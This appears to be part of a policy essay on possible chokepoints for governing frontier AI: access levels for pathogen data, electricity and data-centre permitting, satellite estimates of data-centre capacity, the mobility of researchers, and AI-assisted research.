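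Congress would also create an independent Pathogen Data Board to write the rules. Scientists would classify a project before collecting data, and a local committee would review the classification by a fixed deadline. The rules would also cover private companies, whereas many American safety rules cover only researchers with government grants.

The proposal would deny data to unapproved users and allow oversight through access records, which would show who was training models on what. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a security organisation in Washington, has proposed similar levels for the models themselves. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) likewise argues that managing access makes it possible to oversee how people use a tool.

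### Data that is already public

Much virus data is already public and beyond control. *VirJenDB*, a public database, holds 15.4 million viral sequences, including 11.5 million from viruses of complex organisms. About 9 million belong to the coronavirus family. The biosecurity specialist Jaime Yassif, writing for NTI, says that removing public data from the internet would probably be futile and could harm research and public health systems that rely on it. Yassif argues for controls on the grounds that most of the data needed to train future biological models does not exist yet.

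How much that helps depends on which data matters most. Evo 2 and the protein experiments show that models do worse without viral sequences, but sequences of known viruses are largely public. The proposed levels place their strictest limits on laboratory measurements of what a virus does. According to Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026), the main worry is data linking viral genetics to traits such as transmissibility. Bloomfield and colleagues assume models need such measurements to learn the most dangerous abilities. They acknowledge that some models already predict useful properties from sequences alone, and say they would have to revise the levels if sequences proved sufficient. Researchers could test the assumption by training models with and without each type of data, but the results might need protection.

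### Medicine and outbreaks

Restrictions would also slow people who are trying to prevent disease. Adalja, Pannu and Inglesby (2026), in *AI and the Future of Medical Countermeasures to Protect Against Biological Threats*, describe AI as a powerful way to speed up developing drugs and vaccines. Jassi Pannu also helped write the proposal for data levels, so the dispute is mostly about how narrow the limits can be. Experience with patients' genetic data is discouraging, because committees at the US National Institutes of Health can take months to consider access requests and scientists have complained of arbitrary refusals.

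A new epidemic is the hardest case. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the limits for pathogens causing a significant, ongoing outbreak. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) argues that this exception would be hardest to apply when it mattered most. Scientists shared the first genome of the new coronavirus on 10 January 2020, and vaccine designers at Moderna and BioNTech were using data on the virus before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. A panel would have had to decide whether to lift the limits before anyone knew how far the virus would spread. One remedy would be to exempt any newly detected human virus automatically and have the panel decide afterwards whether to end the exemption. That would briefly expose some dangerous data, and any copies made during that time would remain outside the controls permanently.

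### Who would decide

Someone has to decide which knowledge is dangerous. *Position: The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) points out that filters can remove historical events or political viewpoints as easily as virology. Better language models are making such filtering cheaper. A government that altered public datasets could also influence models developed elsewhere without the developers knowing.

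Trump and colleagues raise a related concern that if companies choose trusted users on the basis of contracts and prestige, they could exclude public health laboratories in the countries most exposed to outbreaks. Bloomfield and colleagues propose precise rules, a right of appeal and a board that neither funds the research nor opposes it. These safeguards would reduce arbitrary decisions in a country with independent courts, but would help less where the government itself wants to censor.

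### How long control of new data could last

New pathogen measurements are harder to obtain than text because producing them takes a laboratory, specialised equipment and trained staff. Large public programmes produce some of the most useful biological datasets. *Aligning innovation and security in AI-enabled biotechnology* gives as examples the US Department of Energy's genome institute and CEPI, an international coalition that funds vaccine development. Funders could therefore attach access conditions before the work starts, when there is no data to copy.

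In the supply model, the supply elasticity of existing text is practically unlimited, while that of new pathogen measurements is low for now. Elasticity for pathogen measurements would rise if instruments became cheaper or more countries built suitable laboratories. Bloomfield and colleagues think the system can work in the long run only if every country with major biological laboratories adopts similar rules. A single leak would also permanently end control of a dataset. So the controls could plausibly last for years at a few well-run facilities, but no government has yet tried them on such data.

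## Electricity for data centres

Electricity is a better chokepoint than data in that it cannot be copied and a data centre that needs hundreds of megawatts is hard to hide. But almost every country generates its own electricity, so no government can withhold it from a rival the way the Netherlands withholds lithography machines. A government can only decide what gets built and connected on its own territory, and monitor what others build.

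### How much power AI needs

Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* ranks sites by IT power, the most their computing equipment can draw. Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, which Anthropic uses, ranked first in November at about 1,037 megawatts (MW). Colossus 2 had 946 MW and OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, had 824 MW. The city of San Diego uses about 800 MW on average. Cooling and other equipment typically add 20 to 40 percent to a site's IT power at peak. The record for a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

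AI draws tens of gigawatts worldwide, about as much as New York state at its peak (Ostrovsky 2026, *What you need to know about AI energy use*). That is only a few percent of electricity use in the United States, but if the trend continues, American AI data centres could need 100 gigawatts by 2030, compared with the 120 gigawatts that all of American industry averaged in 2025.

Electricity is nevertheless a small part of what AI costs. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, modelled a 100 MW American data centre over twelve years and found that electricity came to less than 5 percent of revenue under its main assumptions. Doubling the price of electricity would cost the owner $441 million, so the original bill must be about the same. Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts the cost of building a data centre, including chips, at $38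 billion per gigawatt, or $3.8 billion for one of this size. Electricity is therefore roughly a tenth of the combined cost of construction, chips and power, and even a tenfold rise in its price would not quite double that total.

A year's delay would cost the same data centre about $550 million, which is more than it would lose if the price of power doubled. Developers will therefore pay a great deal to get power sooner, and they choose a source mostly by how long it takes to deliver.

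### Where new power comes from

| Source | Time needed | Main obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Grid connection | About three years in Scotland, five or more elsewhere in Britain; American power plants waited a median of 55 months in 2023 | Queues for engineering studies, new lines, transformers |
| On-site gas turbines | 122 days for one 140 MW data centre; about three years for newly ordered turbines | Manufacturers' backlogs, air-pollution permits |
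| Solar with batteries | One to three years | Grid queues; batteries run down within hours |
| Existing nuclear plants | Months to sign a contract, two to four years to restart a closed reactor | Few closed reactors to restart |

The times for newly ordered turbines, solar and nuclear come from Orrerie's *The Power Bill* and are rough. The American grid figure comes from Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026), which argues that the country has enough electricity but takes too long to connect new users and power plants. Before connecting anything large, grid operators simulate its effect at peak demand and work out which lines need upgrading. They usually take requests in order of arrival, so developers apply early and in several places. Applicants have withdrawn 72 percent of requests made since 2000, and each withdrawal can force the operator to redo studies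 for the projects behind it.

Developers can avoid waiting for a grid connection by installing gas turbines on site. When xAI's first Memphis data centre opened in 2024, the grid could reportedly supply only 8 MW, so the company installed 422 MW of turbines. This approach has become slower as other developers have adopted it. Foley & Lardner's *The Great Power Up* reports that waits for large transformers have grown from months to years and that gas turbines and engines are even scarcer.

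Solar plants and batteries have grown fastest where connecting to the grid is easy. In Texas, peak solar output rose from 4 gigawatts in December 2020 to 29.8 gigawatts in September 2025, and batteries went from almost nothing to 8.6 gigawatts. A data centre that runs day and night still needs another source when the batteries are empty. A contract with a working nuclear plant provides steady power quickly, but it mostly diverts output from other customers, whereas restarting a closed plant adds supply.

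The existing grid also has some spare capacity, because engineers build it to meet demand in a few peak hours a year. Ostrovsky cites an estimate that American grids could take on 76 gigawatts of new demand if data centres cut their yearly use by 0.25 percent by partly shutting down at peak times. Few data centres do this, and it is technically difficult during a training run.

In the supply model from the first section, the supply elasticity of electricity is low over a year or two and much higher over five years. Ostrovsky thinks American electricity supply will probably keep up with demand from AI. If so, power shortages will affect the location and timing of data centres more than the total amount built.

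### Why cheap power does not make up for weak chips

China is in a stronger position than the United States on electricity. It uses about twice as much overall, although ARI estimates that its data centres used less in 2024, at 140 terawatt-hours compared with 184 to 231 in the United States. The electricity analyst David Fishman told Fortune that China's demand grows each year by more than Germany's entire consumption. American electricity use was almost flat from 2005 to 2023.

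Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia reportedly subsidise up to half the electricity bill of large data centres that use Chinese chips, according to Sinolytics' *China's AI compute centers*. If electricity is a tenth of the total cost, as in the American example, halving the bill cuts the total by about 5 percent.

Huawei's Horinger site in Inner Mongolia shows the limits of this advantage. It has 7 percent of Colossus 2's computing capacity but uses 18 percent as much power, providing about 480 H100-equivalents per megawatt compared with Colossus 2's 1,200. China could supply the roughly 2.4 gigawatts needed to match Colossus 2 with chips like Horinger's, but it would also need 14 times as many chips as Horinger holds, which is more than Huawei's entire output for 2026.

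Trivium China (2026) reports that Inner Mongolia has about 17 percent of China's AI compute and that local officials plan to expand it more than tenfold. Trivium doubts that the plan assumes access to Nvidia chips, which would mean it depends on Chinese factories making enough chips.

### Permission to build

In 2026 American states and towns began to use their power over sites and grid connections to slow data centres. Maine's legislature acted first, voting in April to freeze approvals for large data centres, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed the bill because it would have disrupted jobs at a project already under way (Reuters, *Factbox-A dozen US states weigh data center curbs; Maine governor vetoes bill*, 2026). The bill's sponsor said the veto put electricity customers, the grid and the environment at risk.

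New York followed in July, when Governor Kathy Hochul paused state environmental permits for data centres able to use 50 MW or more until officials finish a study of their effects on the grid, water, air and neighbouring communities. Hochul expects the study to take about a year. Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026) notes that the order sets no deadline and exempts data centres that mainly serve manufacturing, medicine or education. The legislature had passed a broader bill with a 20 MW threshold, which Hochul had not signed by mid-July.

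Texas is usually the easiest large state to build in, but on 3 August Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data centre waiting to connect to the grid run by ERCOT, the operator that supplies about 90 percent of the state's electricity. Developers had asked for 474 gigawatts of new power, about 90 percent of it for data centres, according to Foley & Lardner's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026). ERCOT's record demand is 85.9 gigawatts, so many of these requests are probably speculative. Abbott also complained in the order that some data centres had not answered a state survey of their water and power use. Projects that fail to comply will not be connected.

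The leverage worked quickly, and within a week several operators, including Skybox and Mara, had committed to Abbott's standards (Patel, *More Data Center Operators Commit to Abbott's Texas Standards*, 2026). ERCOT set out to survey more than 400 data centres and finish the audit by December. According to the law firm Pillsbury, auditors are checking each project's readiness, effect on the grid, water supply, public subsidies and ownership.

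Local opposition comes from voters of both parties. Americans voted on 47 local ballot measures about data centres between January and 4 November 2026, and 46 of the results favoured tighter control (Greenwood 2026, *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash*). Boise, Idaho, then temporarily banned new "mega data centers", and Edmond, Oklahoma, extended its pause to June 2027. Memphis had already adopted a 135-day pause after an 18-month one failed in a tied vote.

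Residents object mainly to electricity bills, water use, noise and pollution. The evidence on bills is mixed. Wholesale electricity prices in the mid-Atlantic and Midwest rose 76 percent in early 2026, and an independent monitor attributed up to a quarter of that rise to data centres. But from 2020 to 2025, retail prices often rose more slowly than average in the states with the most data centres.

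It is too early to say whether the moratoria have moved building elsewhere. According to press reports in September, $68 billion of American projects were on hold or otherwise disrupted, but a delayed project has not necessarily moved. Many towns also acted before anyone had applied to build there. For example, Superior, Wisconsin, paused construction after Google proposed a $2 billion data centre in a neighbouring town (Data Center Watch, *Briefing 09/24/2026*, 2026).

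There is better evidence that slow grids push developers away. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite reports of developers choosing Belgium over Germany, where a typical large project takes 42 months. In their model, an extra year's delay drops the United States from second to fifth of ten countries in the value of a new data centre, behind the United Arab Emirates, Finland, Canada and India. A long national moratorium would probably push some building abroad, where American permits do not apply but chip export licences still can.

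None of the main state measures is aimed at AI safety. Regulators could add safety conditions to permits, such as requiring operators to report how many chips they install and who rents them, but environmental and utility agencies would need new legal authority and expertise to use this information. The size limits would also have to be lower, because a site just under New York's 50 MW limit could power roughly 30,000 H100s, enough to reach the European Union's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in about ten days.

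On-site power makes grid rules a weaker chokepoint because a data centre with its own gas turbines can run without a grid connection. In the United States, however, such a data centre still needs an air-quality permit.

### Measuring Horinger from above

The electricity a chip uses turns into heat, and a large data centre needs outdoor equipment to get rid of it. Analysts at Epoch AI search satellite images for cooling units with fans, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. They use each cooling unit's type and the size and number of its fans to estimate how much heat it can remove, then multiply by the number of units and adjust for heat from other equipment. For Google's site in Omaha, which has seven cooling towers with two fans each, they estimated 210.5 MW of cooling, almost exactly the figure in a permit document.

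Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* applies the method to a site that foreign inspectors cannot access. It draws on seven high-resolution satellite images, company disclosures and local government notices. Satellites record different colours at slightly different moments, so a spinning fan appears as a coloured smear, a sign that the building is in use.

| Date | Evidence | IT power | H100-equivalents |
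|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Building 1 complete, fans turning | 42 MW | 19,000 |
| March 2026 | Vapour above Building 1; a crane still over Building 4 | 42 MW | 19,000 |
| May 2026 | Building 4's fans turning, cars parked outside | 87 MW | 41,000 |
| August 2026 | Building 5's fans turning | 170 MW | 81,000 |
| Late December 2026 (forecast) | Building 2, after a completion filing in September | 216 MW | 104,000 |

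Epoch AI says its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time. For Horinger, that means a range of roughly 120 to 240 MW, which would still put its computing capacity at only 5 to 10 percent of Colossus 2's.

The computing figure is less certain than the power figure because no image shows which chips are inside. The researchers infer that they are Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C, based on who owns the site, when it opened and which chips were available. If Huawei had secretly installed smuggled Nvidia chips, the site would have much more computing capacity with the same fans and heat output.

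### What satellites miss

Images do not show what a data centre's chips are computing, and they rarely show who is using the data centre, since AI companies often rent space under secret contracts.

Some data centres' power use is hard to estimate from outside. Amazon's standard buildings, for example, can hold tens of thousands of its AI chips but have no obvious external fans. Misidentifying the cooling equipment also causes large errors. Epoch AI first estimated 1.5 gigawatts for a single Microsoft building in Wisconsin because it mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. In the United States, researchers can check such figures against air-quality permits, which list the backup generators, and against grid operators' announcements. Drones with thermal cameras also help show whether a site is running. Outsiders have fewer of these checks in China.

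The larger problem is incomplete coverage. On 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database included 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 percent interval of 30 to 79 percent. Sites below 100 MW are the hardest to find, but they can still be large enough to matter for AI regulation. At 25 MW per 20,000 H100s, a 100 MW site could run 80,000, enough to reach California's threshold of 10^26 operations in about five weeks.

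As chips improve, a given amount of computing will become harder to detect from its power use. The record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months, faster than the record for power, which implies that the power needed for the same computing halves about every two years. The leading sites will stay visible because they are growing so fast, but computing that takes 100 MW today could need only 50 MW by late 2028. To find sites of that size, regulators would need a registry of where chips went. A building that gives off a lot of heat but has no registered chips would then be a reason to inspect.

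## Researchers and engineers

Few people know how to improve the most capable models, and training more people takes years, so they seem scarcer than text or electricity. But they can move abroad, change citizenship and teach others what they know, and a government that tries to prevent this is restricting their freedom.

### Where the researchers are

Nobody has a reliable count of the people who advance frontier AI, but DeepSeek gives a sense of the scale. Its seven main papers have 356 authors, 31 of whom worked on all seven, according to a study that Emerson Johnston and Amy Zegart of Stanford's Hoover Institution updated in June 2026.

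Most of these authors had little or no American training. Of the 271 with traceable careers, 145 had worked only at Chinese institutions. The 80 with some American experience have more citations on average than the rest, and most of them now work in China. A year earlier, Johnston and Zegart found in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* that 63 percent of DeepSeek authors with American ties had spent only one year in the country. Tighter American visa rules could therefore have cost DeepSeek some of its best-known researchers, but not most of its staff.

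The United States has kept most of the Chinese researchers who settled there. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, followed 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019 and had papers at that year's NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. By 2025, 87 were still in the country, ten had moved to China and three had gone elsewhere. Even a few departures can matter, since the ten who moved to China included Yang Zhilin, who founded Moonshot.

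Researchers stay partly because of pay. Epoch AI estimates that a junior researcher at OpenAI or Anthropic earns a salary of about $350,000 a year, roughly twice what DeepSeek pays after adjusting for the cost of living.

The United States is doing less well at attracting newcomers. The share of NeurIPS researchers who had started out in China rose from 29 percent in 2019 to half in 2025, according to figures from The Economist in City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race*. Chinese institutions employed 11 percent of the top researchers at the conference in 2019 and 28 percent in 2022, while the American share fell from 59 to 42 percent. China already trains so many researchers that foreign governments could at most deny it particular skills, not talent in general.

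### Barring one's own people from helping

The United States has tried to use skilled workers as a chokepoint in chipmaking. In October 2022 it began requiring "US persons" to get a licence before supporting the development or production of advanced chips at plants in China. The term covers citizens, permanent residents and anyone physically in the United States. The rule applied even if every machine in the plant came from another country.

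American toolmakers responded to the rule immediately by pulling their engineers out of the memory company YMTC, and ASML told its American employees to stop serving Chinese customers. The Wall Street Journal counted at least 43 American citizens among the senior executives of 16 listed Chinese chip companies, who had to choose between their jobs and their American citizenship. Gerald Yin, who founded the toolmaker AMEC, later gave up his citizenship. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security exempted Americans working for companies based in the United States or allied countries, because other rules already covered what those companies sold.

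Factories can't stockpile engineers, so withdrawing them disrupts production sooner than stopping machine sales does. But the rule did not bind Dutch, Taiwanese or Korean engineers, whom Chinese companies had been recruiting for years. Liang Mong-song, a former senior researcher at TSMC, joined SMIC in 2017 and led its work on advanced chips. Reuters reported in December 2025 that China had offered foreign-based chip specialists signing bonuses of $420,000 to $700,000, and that some former ASML engineers worked under false names on the country's EUV prototype. ASML's employees sign confidentiality agreements, but a European company has little chance of enforcing one in China.

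### Stopping people from leaving

Other governments have restricted travel. Taiwan changed its laws in 2022 to require people who work on key technologies with government funding to get permission before visiting China. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States, and The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees had to hand in their passports. Beijing has published no such rules, so outsiders can't tell how many people are affected.

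Such limits can keep staff from taking secrets to a competitor. They may also discourage researchers abroad from coming home, since anyone who returns might not be able to leave again. Nobody has measured either effect.

The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a United Nations treaty, gives everyone the right to leave any country, including their own. It allows exceptions for national security, but they must be necessary and proportionate. China has signed but not ratified the treaty. A rule like the American one is easier to defend because it forbids a kind of work and does not restrict where people can go. But it treats colleagues with the same knowledge differently because of their nationality.

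Suspicion can also fall on people who have done nothing wrong. From 2018, American prosecutors brought a series of cases against Chinese researchers, many of which collapsed. Sheehan and Zhuang cite a 2021 survey in which 42 percent of university researchers who identified as Chinese said they felt racially profiled by the government. Driving such people out gives a rival the expertise that denial is meant to withhold. In 1955, after holding the rocket scientist Qian Xuesen under partial house arrest for five years, the United States let him go to China, where he led the missile programme.

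### Can researchers replace chips?

If good researchers could make up for missing chips, chip controls would be less effective against a country with plenty of talent. Whether researchers can do this depends on the elasticity of substitution between research labour and the compute used for experiments.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers, and the companies responded by using so much more compute per employee that the share of research spending going to wages fell. A shift in spending towards the input that became cheaper implies that the two are good substitutes, and this calculation gives an elasticity of 2.58.

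Their other calculation assumes that researchers need experiments close in size to the latest model. Models grew so quickly that the cost of one such experiment rose faster than wages, even though each unit of compute became cheaper. Under this assumption, companies spent a growing share of their money on experiments even as these became more expensive, which suggests they had no good alternative. The estimated elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute is −0.10. The true value can't be negative, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without more large experiments.

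The table shows what each estimate would mean for a developer that lost 90 percent of its research compute. The first row uses the equally weighted formula from the first section. The middle row uses a model by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, which *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) also uses. In that model, progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, which implies an elasticity of 1.

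| Elasticity | Research output after losing 90% of compute | Research staff needed to restore it |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 46% | 2.5 times as many |
| 1 | 35% | 6.6 times as many |
| 0 | 10% | No number is enough |

If the first row is right, China could plausibly hire its way around the chip controls. If the last is right, it can't.

The data are too weak to settle the matter. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, one for each company in each year, and no yearly figures for research compute. They assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption fixes the number of large experiments a company can run, which their second calculation depends on, and they acknowledge that the second estimate could be badly wrong. Their first estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, below the dividing line at 1, when they calculated the price of compute differently.

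How far skilled researchers can make up for a shortage of chips probably depends on the size of the experiment. A careful researcher can avoid wasting chips on small tests, but some methods have to be tried at large scale to find out whether they work. A developer with few chips could also settle for smaller models, which need smaller experiments, and stay behind the frontier.

### AI systems that do research

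All of these estimates count only human research labour. Whitfill and Wu assumed that AI contributed nothing to research before 2025, but its contribution is now far from zero.

*OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports OpenAI's estimates of how often its coding agents finish research tasks without human help. In October, the agents completed 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 percent. The agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs but 25 percent at writing the code that runs finished models for users. Researchers probably hand over the tasks they expect an agent to manage, so these rates may not apply to research as a whole.

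In a March 2026 poll of 130 employees in Anthropic's research teams, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with the company's Mythos Preview model as without AI (*When AI builds itself*). In Greenblatt's model, four times the labour with the same compute gives 2.1 times the progress. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI systems, similarly guessed in a July note that researchers would have to become about 3.5 times as productive to double the overall pace of progress.

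METR then examined Anthropic for 11 weeks, with access to internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company's models are improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) points out that the estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the benchmark analysis, and falls to 1.4 times when it includes other companies' models.

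Tadepalli disputes the estimate that AI accounts for 80 percent of the speed-up. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy them more compute for experiments, and that compute causes part of the speed-up. Counting it brings AI's share below half. Even if the company bought the extra compute because of AI, a regulator is more concerned with whether limiting it would slow the acceleration. Tadepalli concludes that limits on research compute would slow the acceleration more than METR's figures suggest.

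*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests research judgement separately from coding. It compares 20 models with 24 human experts on eight AI research problems. Each participant designed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent ran the experiments on a single H100 for up to 40 hours. A model's score is the compute the best human attempt needed to reach a given result, divided by the compute the model needed. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a 95 percent interval of 1.15 to 4.37, at about a thirtieth of the experts' cost. The best models' scores have doubled every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before.

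This is good evidence that judgement can replace some compute in small experiments. But the tasks were easy to check and gave quick feedback, and the participants did not choose which problems to work on. The models' final results, not adjusted for compute, improved no faster in 2026 than before.

### Why this makes chips matter more

If AI systems can do research, a country with chips but few experts can run models instead of recruiting people. Talent would then be a weaker chokepoint, because a government could keep its best researchers at home without stopping others from getting similar work done. Anyone can pay to use Opus 5.5, and open-weight models trail the best closed ones by months.

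It also changes what a shortage of chips does. In Whitfill and Wu's model, once AI can do a researcher's job,

research labour = human researchers + (algorithm quality × chips running AI) / compute needed per AI researcher

If AI does nearly all the research, a developer that loses 90 percent of its chips loses 90 percent of both its experiments and its automated researchers. Its research output falls to about a tenth whether the elasticity of substitution between the two is 2.58 or 0, because both have shrunk by the same proportion. Which estimate is right then matters much less for chip controls.

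AI use by researchers already takes a lot of compute. OpenAI reported that its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, and Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the heaviest users reached $23,000. At $2 an hour, $2,400 would rent 50 H100s for a day. The actual computing cost is probably lower than the list price, but a company short of chips has to choose between running AI researchers and running their experiments.

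Human researchers still limit progress as long as some tasks need them. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) derives the limit when compute is unlimited:

maximum research capacity = human labour / (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ))

Here α is the share of tasks AI can do, and σ, which must be below 1, measures how easily one task can replace another. With σ at 0.5, the ceiling is four times human labour when AI can do half the tasks and 100 times when it can do 90 percent. So the people who do the remaining tasks become more valuable until AI can do those too. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks (*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026).

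### What staff can reveal

Employees know what a data centre is computing, which satellite images and rental bills do not show. METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees for its assessment. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), based on the same access, METR agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe was low in July, but judged it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed an early warning threshold. On 10 November Anthropic said it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models. Outsiders learned all this because Anthropic invited METR in, and the company could still redact what METR published. Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena the full version.

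Whistleblowers can act without their company's permission. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. It dropped the terms after Vox reported them. California's SB 53 now bars large developers from punishing employees who work on safety risks if they report a serious danger to the authorities, and requires the biggest to set up an anonymous channel for such reports. The law's protection does not cover most engineers, who may be the first to notice an undeclared training run. Since August 2026, the European Union's whistleblower rules have covered breaches of the AI Act.

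Staff are a weaker check on a government's secret project. In 2002 the UN Security Council gave weapons inspectors the right to interview Iraqi scientists in private. Hans Blix, who led the inspectors, reported two months later that all eleven people asked for interviews in Baghdad would speak only with an Iraqi official present. Records of where researchers work could help reveal the kind of secret recruitment that Barnett describes. ARI wants the American government to collect such records every month to give warning of talent leaving for China.

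Automation will leave fewer people to interview and fewer potential whistleblowers. AI agents produce detailed logs of their work, but the organisation running the project keeps those logs.
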